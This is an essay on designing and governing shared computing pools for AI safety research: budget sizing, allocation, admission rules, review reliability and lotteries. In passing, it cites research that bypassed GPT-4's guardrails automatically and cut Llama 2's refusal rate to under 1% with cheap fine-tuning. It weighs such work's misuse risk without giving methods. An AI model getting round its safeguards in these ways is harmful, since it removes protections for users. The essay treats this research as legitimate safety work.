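The funder doesn't need to know the benefit curve exactly. In the example with five groups, any fixed total between 100,000 and 900,000 hours, divided equally, leaves the groups better off than letting their requests set the total. A funder that bought 250,000 hours, half the ideal amount, would leave each group \$75,000 ahead, compared with \$36,000 when the requests set the total. The margin for error would be narrower in practice because real groups differ, and an equal split may give some of them less than they can use.

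A fixed total also changes the work of the committee. If the committee can ask for more hours whenever two good proposals collide, it never has to say which one is better. Once the total is fixed, an hour for one group is an hour less for another, and the committee has to compare them. (Groups still have a reason to inflate their requests under a fixed total, which is a problem for the formula that divides it.)

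Separating the size of the pool from its division also protects the groups from the funder. If an AI company helps to pay for the pool but votes only on next year's total, it can't take hours away from one group that published something embarrassing about its models. It could still cut the whole pool, but it would have to cut every other group's hours too, in front of the other members.

### What if the committee knows more than the funder?

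The main objection to separation is that the people who read the applications know which good projects got nothing, while the funder may know only what it spent last year. A ceiling based on last year's spending could leave the pool far too small for years, particularly in a field whose experiments are growing.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has dealt with this problem since at least 2008. The experiments at its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) need a great deal of computing, which institutions in many countries supply. The people who check the experiments' requests are separate from the people who pay. According to CERN's *LHC Computing Resources Scrutiny Group (CRSG)*, the experiments present their requests to a review board each spring. The scrutiny group then spends several months questioning each experiment about whether its request is justified. It reviews the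 experiment's computing use in the previous year, its request for the next year and its forecasts for the two years after that. In the autumn, the group gives the board its recommendations.

The scrutiny group also compares the requests it has checked with what institutions have pledged, and makes recommendations where the funding seems too low. It has no money of its own. According to CERN's *LHC Resources Review Boards (RRB)*, the board consists of representatives of the funding agencies together with the managements of CERN and the experiments. The scrutiny group's members also come from the paying countries, and *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report* (Sinervo, 2024) lists eleven members from CERN, North America and several parts of Europe. The group's chair was still reporting to the funders in April 2026, according to the agenda of CERN's *Plenary RRB 62nd Meeting* (2026).

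The people who read requests do have information the funder needs, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean they should set the total. They can report what they learn and leave the decision to the funder. The OECD's version of top-down budgeting also allows for this, since finance ministries gather information on spending pressures before the government sets the ceiling.

A safety pool couldn't copy CERN's procedure as it stands. The LHC has a few very large experiments whose managers can forecast their computing three years ahead. A safety pool might have fifty small groups, many of which can't say what they will need by the autumn. Months of questioning would cost more than some of the awards were worth. A short report after each round could do most of the same work if it gave the funder:

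- the total of all claims after technical review, since raw requests reflect a price of zero;
- the number of groups that got less than the smallest useful amount;
- a description of the projects that would have come next if the pool had been 10% larger.

The last of these is the most useful, because it roughly shows the marginal benefit of more computing. If the next projects in line look clearly worth \$2 an hour, the pool is too small. If the committee has trouble filling the extra 10% with projects it is enthusiastic about, the pool is large enough, even if groups requested three times the total. The report should inform the next period's total but not change the current one. Otherwise the committee will go back to asking for more whenever it faces a hard choice.

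### Should members get back what they pay in?

When several governments or donors share the cost of a pool, they may refuse to pay unless their own groups benefit. The same example shows why this condition has some merit, even though it can look like plain selfishness.

Suppose five members each decide how many hours to buy for a common pool, and every hour benefits the members' groups equally. An hour costs \$2 and is worth at most \$4 in total, so the member that buys it gets back at most \$0.80 and therefore buys none. Relying on voluntary contributions thus tends to make the pool too small, whereas adding up requests tends to make it too large. If each member gets exactly the hours it pays for, a \$2 hour is worth up to \$4 to its own group, so it buys 100,000 hours. Allocating hours by contribution therefore solves both problems, but the hours go to the members with the most money, whose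 groups may not have the best proposals.

Contributions and access can be linked in two ways, and the scientific collaborations mostly use the milder one. In the LHC experiments, a country's size in the collaboration determines how much computing it should supply, and the experiment as a whole uses what is supplied. Chakaberia (2026), in *ALICE-USA Computing Project PEAP 2026 Overview*, shows the calculation for the American groups in ALICE, one of the four large LHC experiments. Excluding CERN's own part, these groups hold 44 of the 535 shares in the experiment's common running costs, or 8.22%. ALICE's approved requirement for 2026 is 1,530 units of processing power and 179 petabytes of disk storage, so the American groups should supply 125.8 units and 14.7 petabytes. SKAO, the organisation that runs the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope project, is working towards a similar system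 and expects countries to pledge computing over time in proportion to their contribution to the telescope.

These formulas set what each member owes, but a member may not have the money to provide it. Chakaberia reports that the American project got almost no hardware funding in 2025, and that the price of a comparable server had since doubled. The project's plan for 2026 covers 106 of the 125.8 units it owes with its own processors. To meet the rest, it counts on 20 units of spare time on other machines, which nobody has guaranteed. An operator that promised awards based on such pledges could run short mid-year. A consortium should base the size of its pool on machines already installed or contracts already signed, and add late contributions when they arrive.

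EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, links control more closely to funding. In outline, the EU receives a share of each machine's time equal to its share of the cost, and the country or countries that paid the rest control the remaining time. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts the programme's budget for 2021 to 2027 at about €7 billion, with €3 billion from the EU, a similar amount from participating countries and €900 million from private members. Countries have been willing to pay large sums for machines whose time they partly control, which is consistent with the argument about incentives, though prestige and local industry are surely reasons too.

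A safety consortium could use the same mixture. Suppose three governments pay for 50%, 30% and 20% of a pool of 1,000,000 hours, and their groups have claims of 250,000, 350,000 and 600,000 hours. If the consortium divides the whole pool by contribution, the first government's groups get 500,000 hours and can use only half of them, while the third government's groups get 200,000 and are short by 400,000. If it divides only half of the pool by contribution, the first government's groups get 250,000 hours, which covers their claims. The second and third governments' groups get 150,000 and 100,000, and the advisory body divides the other half of the pool between their remaining claims. All the hours then go to groups that can use them, and every government can tell its parliament that its contribution guaranteed a return.

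The guaranteed part should be as small as the members will accept. Guaranteed shares suit governments better than companies, because a government wants computing hours for groups in its own country, while an AI company with a guaranteed share would be choosing who gets to study its models.

### Reserving part of a general pool for safety

A government that already owns a large machine may not need a separate safety pool, because it can reserve part of that machine for safety research. This adds a decision between the two discussed so far. Someone sets the size of the machine, someone decides what percentage of it goes to safety, and an advisory body recommends how to split that share among groups.

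The US Department of Energy has long divided its machines this way among several programmes, including the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours risky, high-payoff projects connected to the department's mission and also supports work on national emergencies. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), ALCC gets 10% to 30% of the allocable time on each of four large machines. The department announces this range with the call, before reviewers see any proposals, so a strong year for applicants doesn't enlarge the programme. When projects fall behind, ALCC takes back a percentage of their unused hours for its other projects. A set-aside for safety research needs the same rule, or general users will gradually take it over.

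A small percentage of a national supercomputer is a lot of compute for a small field. Five percent of Isambard-AI, the UK supercomputer in Bristol, would be at most about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, or some 270 GPUs running constantly. The Center for AI Safety's cluster has 80 GPUs. A set-aside also wastes less compute than a separate pool, since researchers in other fields can use whatever the safety groups leave idle.

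A set-aside is useful only if it is a minimum. EuroHPC's access policy, as Bas and Acelas described it in 2024, offered up to 20% of the time on AI-capable machines for AI and data-intensive projects, up to 50% of the largest machines for very large projects, and up to 70% of all machines for regular access. These shares add up to well over 100%, so they can't all be guarantees. AI and data-intensive projects offered "up to 20%" may get only 3% in a year when other fields want the machines.

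The general pool's rules may also exclude much of the work that the set-aside is for. In EuroHPC's AI category, projects could spend only 10% of their hours running trained models, which is what most evaluation and interpretability work involves. The minimum request was 7,000 machine-hours, or 28,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per machine, which is more than many small safety projects need. Bas and Acelas recommended dropping the 10% limit and lowering the minimum to about 200 machine-hours. They also proposed what is in effect a safety set-aside, a discretionary compute fund for the EU's AI Office, which would pass most of it on to academics and independent evaluators, along with credits for using companies' models through an API. The programme has changed since 2024 and these figures may be out of date, but a funder should check for similar rules on any machine it plans to use.

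With a set-aside, however, safety groups depend on a machine built for other purposes. A new government can change the priorities of a general pool, as has happened with the US resource. Reviewers of the general calls may also start rejecting safety proposals because safety has its own hours, which would turn the guaranteed minimum into a limit. A set-aside seems the best start where a suitable machine exists, provided the funder commits to the percentage for several years and lets safety groups apply to the general calls as well.

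### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

The best-known set-aside of compute for safety was made by a company, OpenAI. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and that the team had never received close to 20%.

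Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, it was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to compute secured by mid-2023. If a company had 100 units then and pledged 20 of them to safety, those 20 would be only 2% of its compute once it had grown to 1,000 units. The pledge also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so nobody could tell after ten months whether OpenAI was behind schedule.

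If Fortune's sources were right, the pledge failed when the team's requests came up for approval. The company had announced a total, but its managers still decided day by day who got GPUs, and they also had products to ship. No outside party controlled the GPU hours or published how many the team had used. Announcing a percentage does little good if the people who control the machines urgently need the same GPUs for other work.

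NVIDIA's pledge of October 2026 is the nearest comparison from the last two years, although it is for outside researchers and NVIDIA stated it in dollars. At the mid-October market price of \$2.74 an hour, \$50 million a year would buy about 18.2 million H100-hours, or roughly 2,080 GPUs running all year. At that week's median advertised price of \$3.53, it would buy 14.2 million H100-hours. The amount of computing donated therefore depends on the price NVIDIA uses to value it. An advisory body offered a gift like this should ask for a number of hours per quarter on a named chip, held by an operator outside the company, and should publish how many hours the donor has delivered.

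### Could one nonprofit buy compute for everyone?

*Just Compute*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a nonprofit, rather than a government or company, raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give academics and other nonprofits access to them. It would support work in areas including safety, ethics and AI for science. Donors could earmark gifts for particular areas, though part of each gift might have to go to whatever the organisation considers most important.

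The proposal includes the claim, not made for ordinary science pools, that buying up chips would slow the leading AI companies by leaving fewer for them. The effect would be small. At \$2.74 an hour, \$1 billion would rent about 42,000 H100s for a year. Bas and Acelas reported in 2024 that one company, xAI, already had a cluster of 100,000. Chipmakers may also respond to extra demand by making more chips.

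Commenters asked why one organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and vet applicants when it could give groups money to spend on any cloud or on something else. One reply was that GPU-hours may be underpriced now. If AI systems can soon do valuable research on their own, an hour on a GPU could become worth far more, which would benefit a group that held hours but not one that held ordinary cloud credits. A funder betting on that price rise could just as easily lose. The proposer conceded that running a data centre probably made no sense because of the overhead, but still thought that an organisation specialising in compute could be run efficiently and would appeal clearly to donors.

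*Just Compute* would have one nonprofit raise the money, choose the size of the pool, run the machines and pick the recipients. Its staff would have a strong incentive to see unmet need, because they would use it to appeal to donors. Earmarks would also settle part of the split in advance. If donors earmarked 80% of the hours for their favourite topics, an advisory body could allocate only the other 20%. One commenter expected donors to prefer their own favourites to a mixture, but another replied that most major donors have no time to vet research and would gladly leave it to someone else. If the second commenter is right, the nonprofit could give up earmarks and let an independent committee divide the hours. It would then resemble the consortium pools above, with a more ambitious budget.

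### Is compute the right thing to buy?

A funder deciding the size of a pool also has to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, a discussion on the same forum, begins with a supporter of safety research who worries about single experiments that cost \$5,000 to \$50,000. This person argues that individual experiments may get almost no scrutiny, while hiring decisions get some, and that some compute budgets could spend the equivalent of a good yearly salary in a month or even days.

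One commenter thinks a \$10,000 compute bill is very unlikely to determine whether a safety project is worth doing, since the researchers' time typically costs far more. That seems right for small projects. At \$2.74 an hour, \$10,000 buys about 3,650 H100-hours, which is plenty for many interpretability studies. But the argument doesn't apply to the large awards that pools exist to make. The minimum of 200,000 GPU-hours in the UK's AI for Science call would cost \$548,000 at that price, more than the salaries of several researchers. At that scale compute is the main expense, and a funder should ask what the same money would achieve if spent on salaries.

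Another commenter would give very little more donated money to experiments of any size, arguing that AI companies already run many of them and that experiments on present systems don't address the main difficulty. The commenter is worried about a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. If this view is correct, researchers may learn little from today's models about the systems that matter, and most of the pool would be wasted however well a committee divided it.

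Few people who run experiments would accept the second half of this argument, and the results from a compute pool can't settle it. But the first half doesn't depend on it. If companies already run a certain kind of experiment at large scale, repeating it with public hours adds little, unless the purpose is an independent check. The median project in published papers used four GPUs, which also suggests that many groups could do more with another engineer than with another thousand hours of computing.

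This is another reason not to let the advisory body set the total. A committee of people who do computational experiments is unlikely to conclude that the money should go to theory or salaries, and considering those alternatives won't be part of its job. The funder can compare them. It could start with a fairly small pool, keep part of the budget in cash for a year, and expand the pool only if the committee's list of narrowly rejected projects includes some that the funder would rather pay for than another researcher.

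## Which research should be admitted, and must it be judged?

A pool for safety research needs a rule for what counts as safety research. The rule is hard to write because the same work often makes AI systems both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this method because they wanted models to act on human intentions. The method also made chatbots far more useful and therefore far more profitable.

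Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, often fail to separate safety from general capability. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) summarises the Center's research on "safetywashing", which found that most benchmarks for language models correlate strongly with general capabilities, even benchmarks meant to measure safety. Suppose that, across existing models, every 10 extra points on capability tests come with 6 extra points on a truthfulness test. A new training method raises a model's capability score by 5 points and its truthfulness score by 4. The capability gain would normally bring 3 of those 4 points, so only 1 point is a distinct gain in safety.

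A high correlation weakens the case for giving such research scarce computing hours meant for safety, because AI companies already have commercial reasons to do it. The research still has some value, because truthfulness might stop improving in more capable models, and somebody has to keep measuring it to find out.

### Topic, effect and misuse

The simplest admission test is a list of topics. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, used one for a 2026 call advertised in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. One of the call's three aims is to explain why models given today's safety training still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar conditions. Applicants can see in advance whether they fit the list, and staff can check in a few minutes. But researchers can describe almost any project in the list's terms, and the list goes out of date as models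 change.

One test for admission is a project's likely effect if it succeeds. The Center for AI Safety uses this test for its cluster, along with a list of topics. It excludes work that improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems, and work that improves safety only as a consequence of improving those capabilities. This test comes closer to what a funder cares about, but it requires reviewers to predict how the research will turn out.

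The third option is to ask whether the results could help someone do harm. A lot of good safety research fails this test. One paper that the Center for AI Safety supported showed how to bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails automatically. Another showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 on harmful requests to below 1%. An attacker could learn from both papers, but so could the companies and governments that had assumed those safeguards were stronger.

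The tests give different results for real projects. The last project in the table received funding from the UK's Alignment Project, and the others used the Center's cluster. The judgements are rough, and a reviewer could dispute several of them.

| Project | Safety topic? | Could raise general capabilities? | Could help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing GPT-4's guardrails automatically | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
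| Detecting a model's lies with unrelated follow-up questions | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Showing that models trained on "A is B" don't learn "B is A" | Arguably | Yes, if someone fixes the flaw | No |
| Using machine learning to detect Android malware | Only on a broad definition | Hardly | A little |
| Making AI training more predictable with a new optimiser | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

The optimiser project is the hardest case. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. A committee that applied the Center's exclusion strictly might reject the project because of that test, though the work on predicting and steering training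 could matter a great deal for safety.

A committee can use all three tests if each serves a different purpose. A broad list of topics can screen out clearly irrelevant applications. For the rest, the committee could ask on the form what would become safer if the project worked, and why ordinary commercial progress wouldn't achieve it. The misuse test works better for setting conditions than for refusing admission. The committee could require researchers who want to break a model's safeguards to warn the developer before publishing, or to work on separate machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows for this kind of arrangement, accepting projects on new threats if they are relevant and useful, and letting applicants request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons.

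### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety launched its free cluster in February 2023. It is the best available example of a computing pool for safety research, partly because its rules are unusual. Center staff must approve each project, but a group with an approved project has no limit on GPUs or GPU-hours.

This works because a scheduling program divides the machines from day to day. A job's priority depends on its size, how long it has waited and how much its group has used compared with other groups, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. A group that has just used a lot of GPUs moves down the queue, and large jobs get lower priority unless staff raise it. No job can run for more than 48 hours without special permission.

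Groups have little reason to exaggerate their needs under this system, since nobody awards them hours in advance. But they also can't count on getting any particular amount. The Center for AI Safety warns that it may be impossible to reserve GPUs in the weeks before conference deadlines. The queue also favours groups that always have another job ready, whether or not the job matters much.

The Center reviews projects three times a year, in early February, June and October, just after the deadlines for three major machine learning conferences. New projects get access for one or two four-month periods. To keep access, the lead researcher has to report on progress at each review. Extensions depend on the strength of the proposal and on what the team has produced with the cluster. The lead researcher can add four collaborators without asking. Early-career researchers and people in training programmes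 usually get access to only some of the machines.

The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that by November 2023 the cluster had about 200 users on 63 projects and had contributed to 32 papers. In its user survey, 70% of the labs that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had sped up their work significantly. The Center didn't say how many labs replied, and labs that receive free computing have a reason to praise it.

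By the end of 2024, the Center for AI Safety counted about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year. If 256 GPUs ran nonstop throughout 2024, they supplied about 2.25 million GPU-hours, or an average of at most 29,000 for each of that year's papers. That is modest for large AI experiments, though some of these projects probably also used other machines. The paper count doesn't measure how many of the papers improved safety, or how many would have appeared anyway.

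The current size of the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster is uncertain. The Center describes it as 256 A100 GPUs but has also published a figure of 80 GPUs. *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, a form that was online in 2025, gave the larger figure, as did the technical documentation in December 2025.

Access has narrowed since the launch. The 2025 form said that the Center wasn't accepting applications and that, because capacity was limited, the form was primarily for professors. The Center's website says outsiders can apply only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, which offered the Center's computing to the 27 projects in its first safety programme.

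The lack of a cap may partly explain this. If all 63 projects from 2023 had been active at once, 256 GPUs would have given them an average of about four each, or about two each with twice as many projects. When groups have no fixed awards, every new project slows the existing ones, and the operator's main way to protect them is to stop admitting more. The Center also admits the projects, runs the machines and uses them for its own research. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is an author of several papers on its list. A public pool would need a clearer separation between the people who approve projects and the people who benefit from them.

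### How the Alignment Project chooses

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project does much more reviewing. In its first round it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a process in which applicants first submit a short expression of interest. Reviewers assess it for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spend three or four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. An independent panel assesses the full proposals, and a selection board makes the final decision.

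The UK AI Security Institute keeps sponsors off its final panel because they might favour the projects they have helped. But sponsors do review the expressions of interest, the stage where most applicants failed, and about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications never reached the independent panel. The published timetable also allowed only about a week between the deadline and the first results, though the institute set it before knowing that 800 applications would arrive and may have taken longer. A pool that expects heavy demand should put its most careful and independent reviewers on the first stage.

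Every application has to pass all five criteria. The innovation criterion requires more than incremental improvement, which could be a mistake for a compute pool. Repeating an AI company's experiment to check its safety claim isn't especially original, but such independent checks are among the best reasons to give outsiders computing.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, valued the project's Amazon Web Services cloud credits at up to £5 million. That is about \$6.7 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million, or \$7.5 million. At the October 2026 market price of \$2.74 an hour, the credits would buy up to 2.4 million H100-hours, or about 41,000 for each of the 60 projects. Amazon may charge more than the market price, and many of the projects may need little computing because they are in fields such as economics and mathematics.

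The institute considers the amount requested, the reasons for it, the project's length and its technical needs. It also tells applicants that asking for more won't hurt their chances if they can justify it. This makes sense if reviewers want honest budgets, but it gives applicants no reason to ask for less. It is also easier to be generous with credits from a company that sells computing than with GPUs in a shared cluster.

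OpenAI, one of the AI companies funding the project, said its money doesn't influence how the project selects recipients, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. However, the published procedure lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. The institute wrote that procedure before OpenAI joined, and there is no sign that OpenAI has scored applications this way. A compute pool should leave this provision out of its procedure.

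In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*), but the institute no longer expects one in 2026. Applicants who had been told to revise their ideas and try again now have no obvious place to submit them.

### Equal rations for everyone

A 2026 proposal for a "research commons" would eliminate most of this reviewing. Funders would buy computing, datasets and specialised models and share them with a defined community of researchers, who would not have to show that their projects deserved support. The proposer compares this to a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount regardless of need.

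The proposer would rather let researchers decide what to do with the hours, because they know things about their own ideas that no committee can find out from a form. Applying for hours also takes time. The proposer cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers spent 16% of their working time preparing proposals and another 6.3% on administration before an award. The proposer also argues that if students, journalists and independent scholars all use the commons, more people will defend it when someone tries to cut its budget.

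A commenter objected that if a funder gives away a large amount of computing without controlling who gets it, almost all of it will go to projects the funder wouldn't approve of. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose 50 safety groups share 1,000,000 GPU-hours equally, so each gets 20,000. If 950 other groups join, each group's share falls to 1,000 hours, and the safety groups together get 5% of the pool.

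The proposer accepted much of the objection and separated two worries. Small rations could prevent dangerous uses, because nobody would have enough computing to do much harm, but they wouldn't stop other research from crowding out safety work. The proposer therefore added an admission check based on the type of work. The check would still not judge merit, because the aim is to get research from people who would never apply for a grant.

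This is a reasonable compromise, but it brings back the problem of defining safety research. Someone has to judge whether the Stanford optimiser project counts. A mechanical rule, such as requiring a previous safety publication, would avoid that judgement but exclude many of the newcomers the commons is meant to attract.

Equal rations also don't account for the size of experiments. If every group gets 20,000 hours, one that needs only 3,000 wastes most of its ration, and one that needs 60,000 for a training run can't do the run. It could if two other groups lent it their full rations, and a commons should probably allow that, but persuading them would be an informal kind of merit review. The operator would also have to stop a group from splitting into six to collect six rations.

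The idea seems most useful for small amounts. A pool could give any eligible safety researcher a few hundred or a few thousand hours after a quick check of the topic, and keep the rest for reviewed projects. Giving 200 researchers 500 hours each would use 100,000 hours, a tenth of the example pool.

### How reliable are reviewers?

Reviewers tend to agree about which proposals are weak but disagree about many of the rest. If they could reliably pick out the best projects, abolishing merit review would be hard to justify.

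The most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, which had two separate committees review 10% of its submissions in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance. But if the conference had run the process again, about half of the papers it accepted would have been rejected. Plans for experiments are probably harder to assess than these finished papers.

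Grant reviewers have similar trouble. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found essentially no agreement on which were better. The study shows how little reviewers' scores can separate one good proposal from another. It doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good work from bad, because all of the applications were strong enough to win funding eventually.

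*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) examined 2,705 proposals of all levels of quality to Australia's main medical research funder. The study recalculated the results many times to allow for random variation in panel members' scores. Across these recalculations, 9% of proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. The funder had paid for 620 projects, and 365 of them came from this uncertain group of 788. Luck therefore already decided a large share of the awards, without applicants being able to know it.

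Reviewers' scores somewhat predict a project's later results. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones. The two results are compatible, since scores can predict productivity on average and still be a bad way to choose between two strong proposals. Both studies cover only projects that won funding.

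### Letting a draw decide the close cases

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, accept any that clearly stand out, and draw lots among those they can't rank.

Suppose 40 groups each ask for 50,000 hours from a pool of 1,000,000, enough for 20 of them. Reviewers agree on accepting 10 proposals and rejecting 12. The other 18 go into a draw for the 10 remaining awards, so each has a 56% chance. The committee doesn't have to invent reasons for ranking these 18.

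A rule should decide which proposals enter the draw, so that the committee can't include or exclude one to suit itself. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2022) describe such a rule in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is, adjusting for how strict each reviewer is. A proposal can enter the draw if its range of plausible ranks includes the funding cut-off, so few proposals qualify when reviewers agree.

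New Zealand's Health Research Council runs one of the longest-running funding lotteries. It has used the lottery since 2013 to award Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Reviewers check whether each anonymous proposal is workable and potentially transformative, and the council draws at random from those that pass. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 325 applicants, of whom 126 replied. Of those, 63% found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% found it unacceptable. For other kinds of grant, only 40% were in favour and 37% were against. Winners liked the lottery more than losers did, so the overall approval rate depends partly on how many of each replied.

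In 2022, the British Academy began a trial of using a draw to award its small grants for the humanities and social sciences. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and the draw selects the winners from those. The Academy reported early signs of more diverse applicants and award-holders. But it changed the whole scheme at once, so there is no group under the old rules to compare with, and other changes in those years may have contributed. The UK's public AI computing resource has also used a draw.

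### Does a draw save time?

*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) estimates from a survey that Australian medical researchers spent 550 working years on 3,727 proposals in a single funding round, an average of 34 working days each. About four in five proposals failed, and researchers who spent longer on a proposal weren't more likely to succeed.

In theory, a lottery should reduce the effort that goes into proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) argue in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* that when few applicants can win, researchers put more and more effort into outcompeting each other, until that effort can cancel out the value of the research. If proposals only have to pass a threshold before a draw, improving them beyond it brings no benefit. But most of the New Zealand applicants said the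 lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications. They still had to pass the threshold, and perhaps they weren't sure where it was.

A shorter form would save time more reliably than a draw. Suppose a researcher's day costs \$400 and one applicant in five succeeds. If each application takes 34 days, the applicants together spend \$68,000 of working time for every award. An award of 10,000 H100-hours is worth \$27,400 at the market price, so the applications would cost more than the award is worth. With a two-day application, the cost falls to \$4,000. Most compute applications are much shorter than medical grant proposals, but an advisory body should still make this calculation before it lengthens the form.

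### Lots of different sizes

Compute awards vary in size, which complicates a draw. If 500,000 hours are left and the first proposal drawn needs 300,000, a second that needs 250,000 won't fit. The committee then has to skip it, cut it or find more hours. Cutting it may leave the group with too little for a usable result, and skipping it means large proposals win less often than small ones with the same scores. One solution is to run separate draws for small and large projects, each with its own share of the hours. The operator should publish the rule before the draw and limit each group to one entry, or groups will divide their projects to get more chances.

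A draw is a poor way to award very large amounts. If one project would take 300,000 of the pool's 1,000,000 hours, reviewers should be able to explain why it deserves them, and the time they spend reviewing it is small compared with the computing time it would use. The misuse check has to come before the draw, because the committee can't easily refuse a dangerous project after it has won.

No trial seems to have randomly assigned proposals to either ordinary review or a lottery and then compared the resulting research. Nobody knows yet whether lotteries lead to better or worse science, and the trials so far provide no evidence about AI safety in particular. The case for a lottery is that reviewers cannot tell close proposals apart, so it is strongest where they have the most trouble doing so.

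A safety pool that chose groups by random draw could produce some of the missing evidence. In the example above, only chance separates the 10 winners from the 8 losers, so a later difference in their results would be a fair estimate of what 50,000 hours adds. Eighteen groups are too few to detect anything but a huge effect, and some losers would find computing elsewhere. But after five or six rounds, the funder could compare about a hundred groups, which would be better evidence than a count of papers that acknowledge the pool.

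## What counts as a group's need?

A group's need for compute can mean the amount it requests, the amount its experiment technically requires, the amount it can't get elsewhere, or the smallest amount that makes the experiment possible. For a single project, the largest of these can be many times the smallest, so a committee has to say which one it means before it compares groups.

Suppose two groups apply to the same pool. A university group wants to train several models on data from which it has removed dangerous material, and requests 100,000 GPU-hours. Computing staff find that the plan requires 50,000, and that the campus cluster could supply 45,000. With fewer models, the group could still answer its main question in 30,000. A nonprofit with no machines wants to test lie-detection methods on open-weight models. It requests 40,000 hours but forgot to allow for failed runs, and staff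 estimate that it needs 60,000. A reduced version would take 10,000.

| Meaning of need | University group | Nonprofit | University's share of a proportional split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | 100,000 | 40,000 | 71% |
| Technical requirement | 50,000 | 60,000 | 45% |
| Not available elsewhere | 5,000 | 60,000 | 8% |
| Smallest useful amount | 30,000 | 10,000 | 75% |

The bottom row is misleading on its own because the university group could get a usable result without the pool, by running its reduced version entirely on the campus cluster.

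Requests are the easiest measure of need to collect but the least informative. Canada's computing centres have found that groups over-request GPUs. How short of compute researchers feel is also a poor guide. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language-processing researchers, found that people at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running experiments.

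Some operators already define need as what a group can't get elsewhere. Under the Kempner Institute's *Compute Governance Guidelines*, researchers can reserve a large block of GPUs only for a project that needs more than Harvard's other facilities offer freely. Alliance Doc's *RAC application guide*, which sets out the rules of Canada's annual competition, tells researchers not to apply if the service available without review would be enough. Everyday shares at Kempner depend less on need. Labs run by its investigators, or by associate faculty who helped pay for the cluster, get roughly three times the share of other associate faculty's labs.

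For a safety pool, the best basis for a group's claim seems to be its technical requirement minus the computing it can already use, with the smallest useful amount recorded next to it. The university group's claim would then be 5,000 hours and the nonprofit's 60,000.

### Estimating a training run

A technical reviewer can estimate the cost of training a language model from four numbers:

GPU-hours = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

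Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that a model does about two operations per parameter to process one token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. If training goes through the data twice, each token counts twice. Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that a real run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

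Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so the run takes about 84 GPU-hours.

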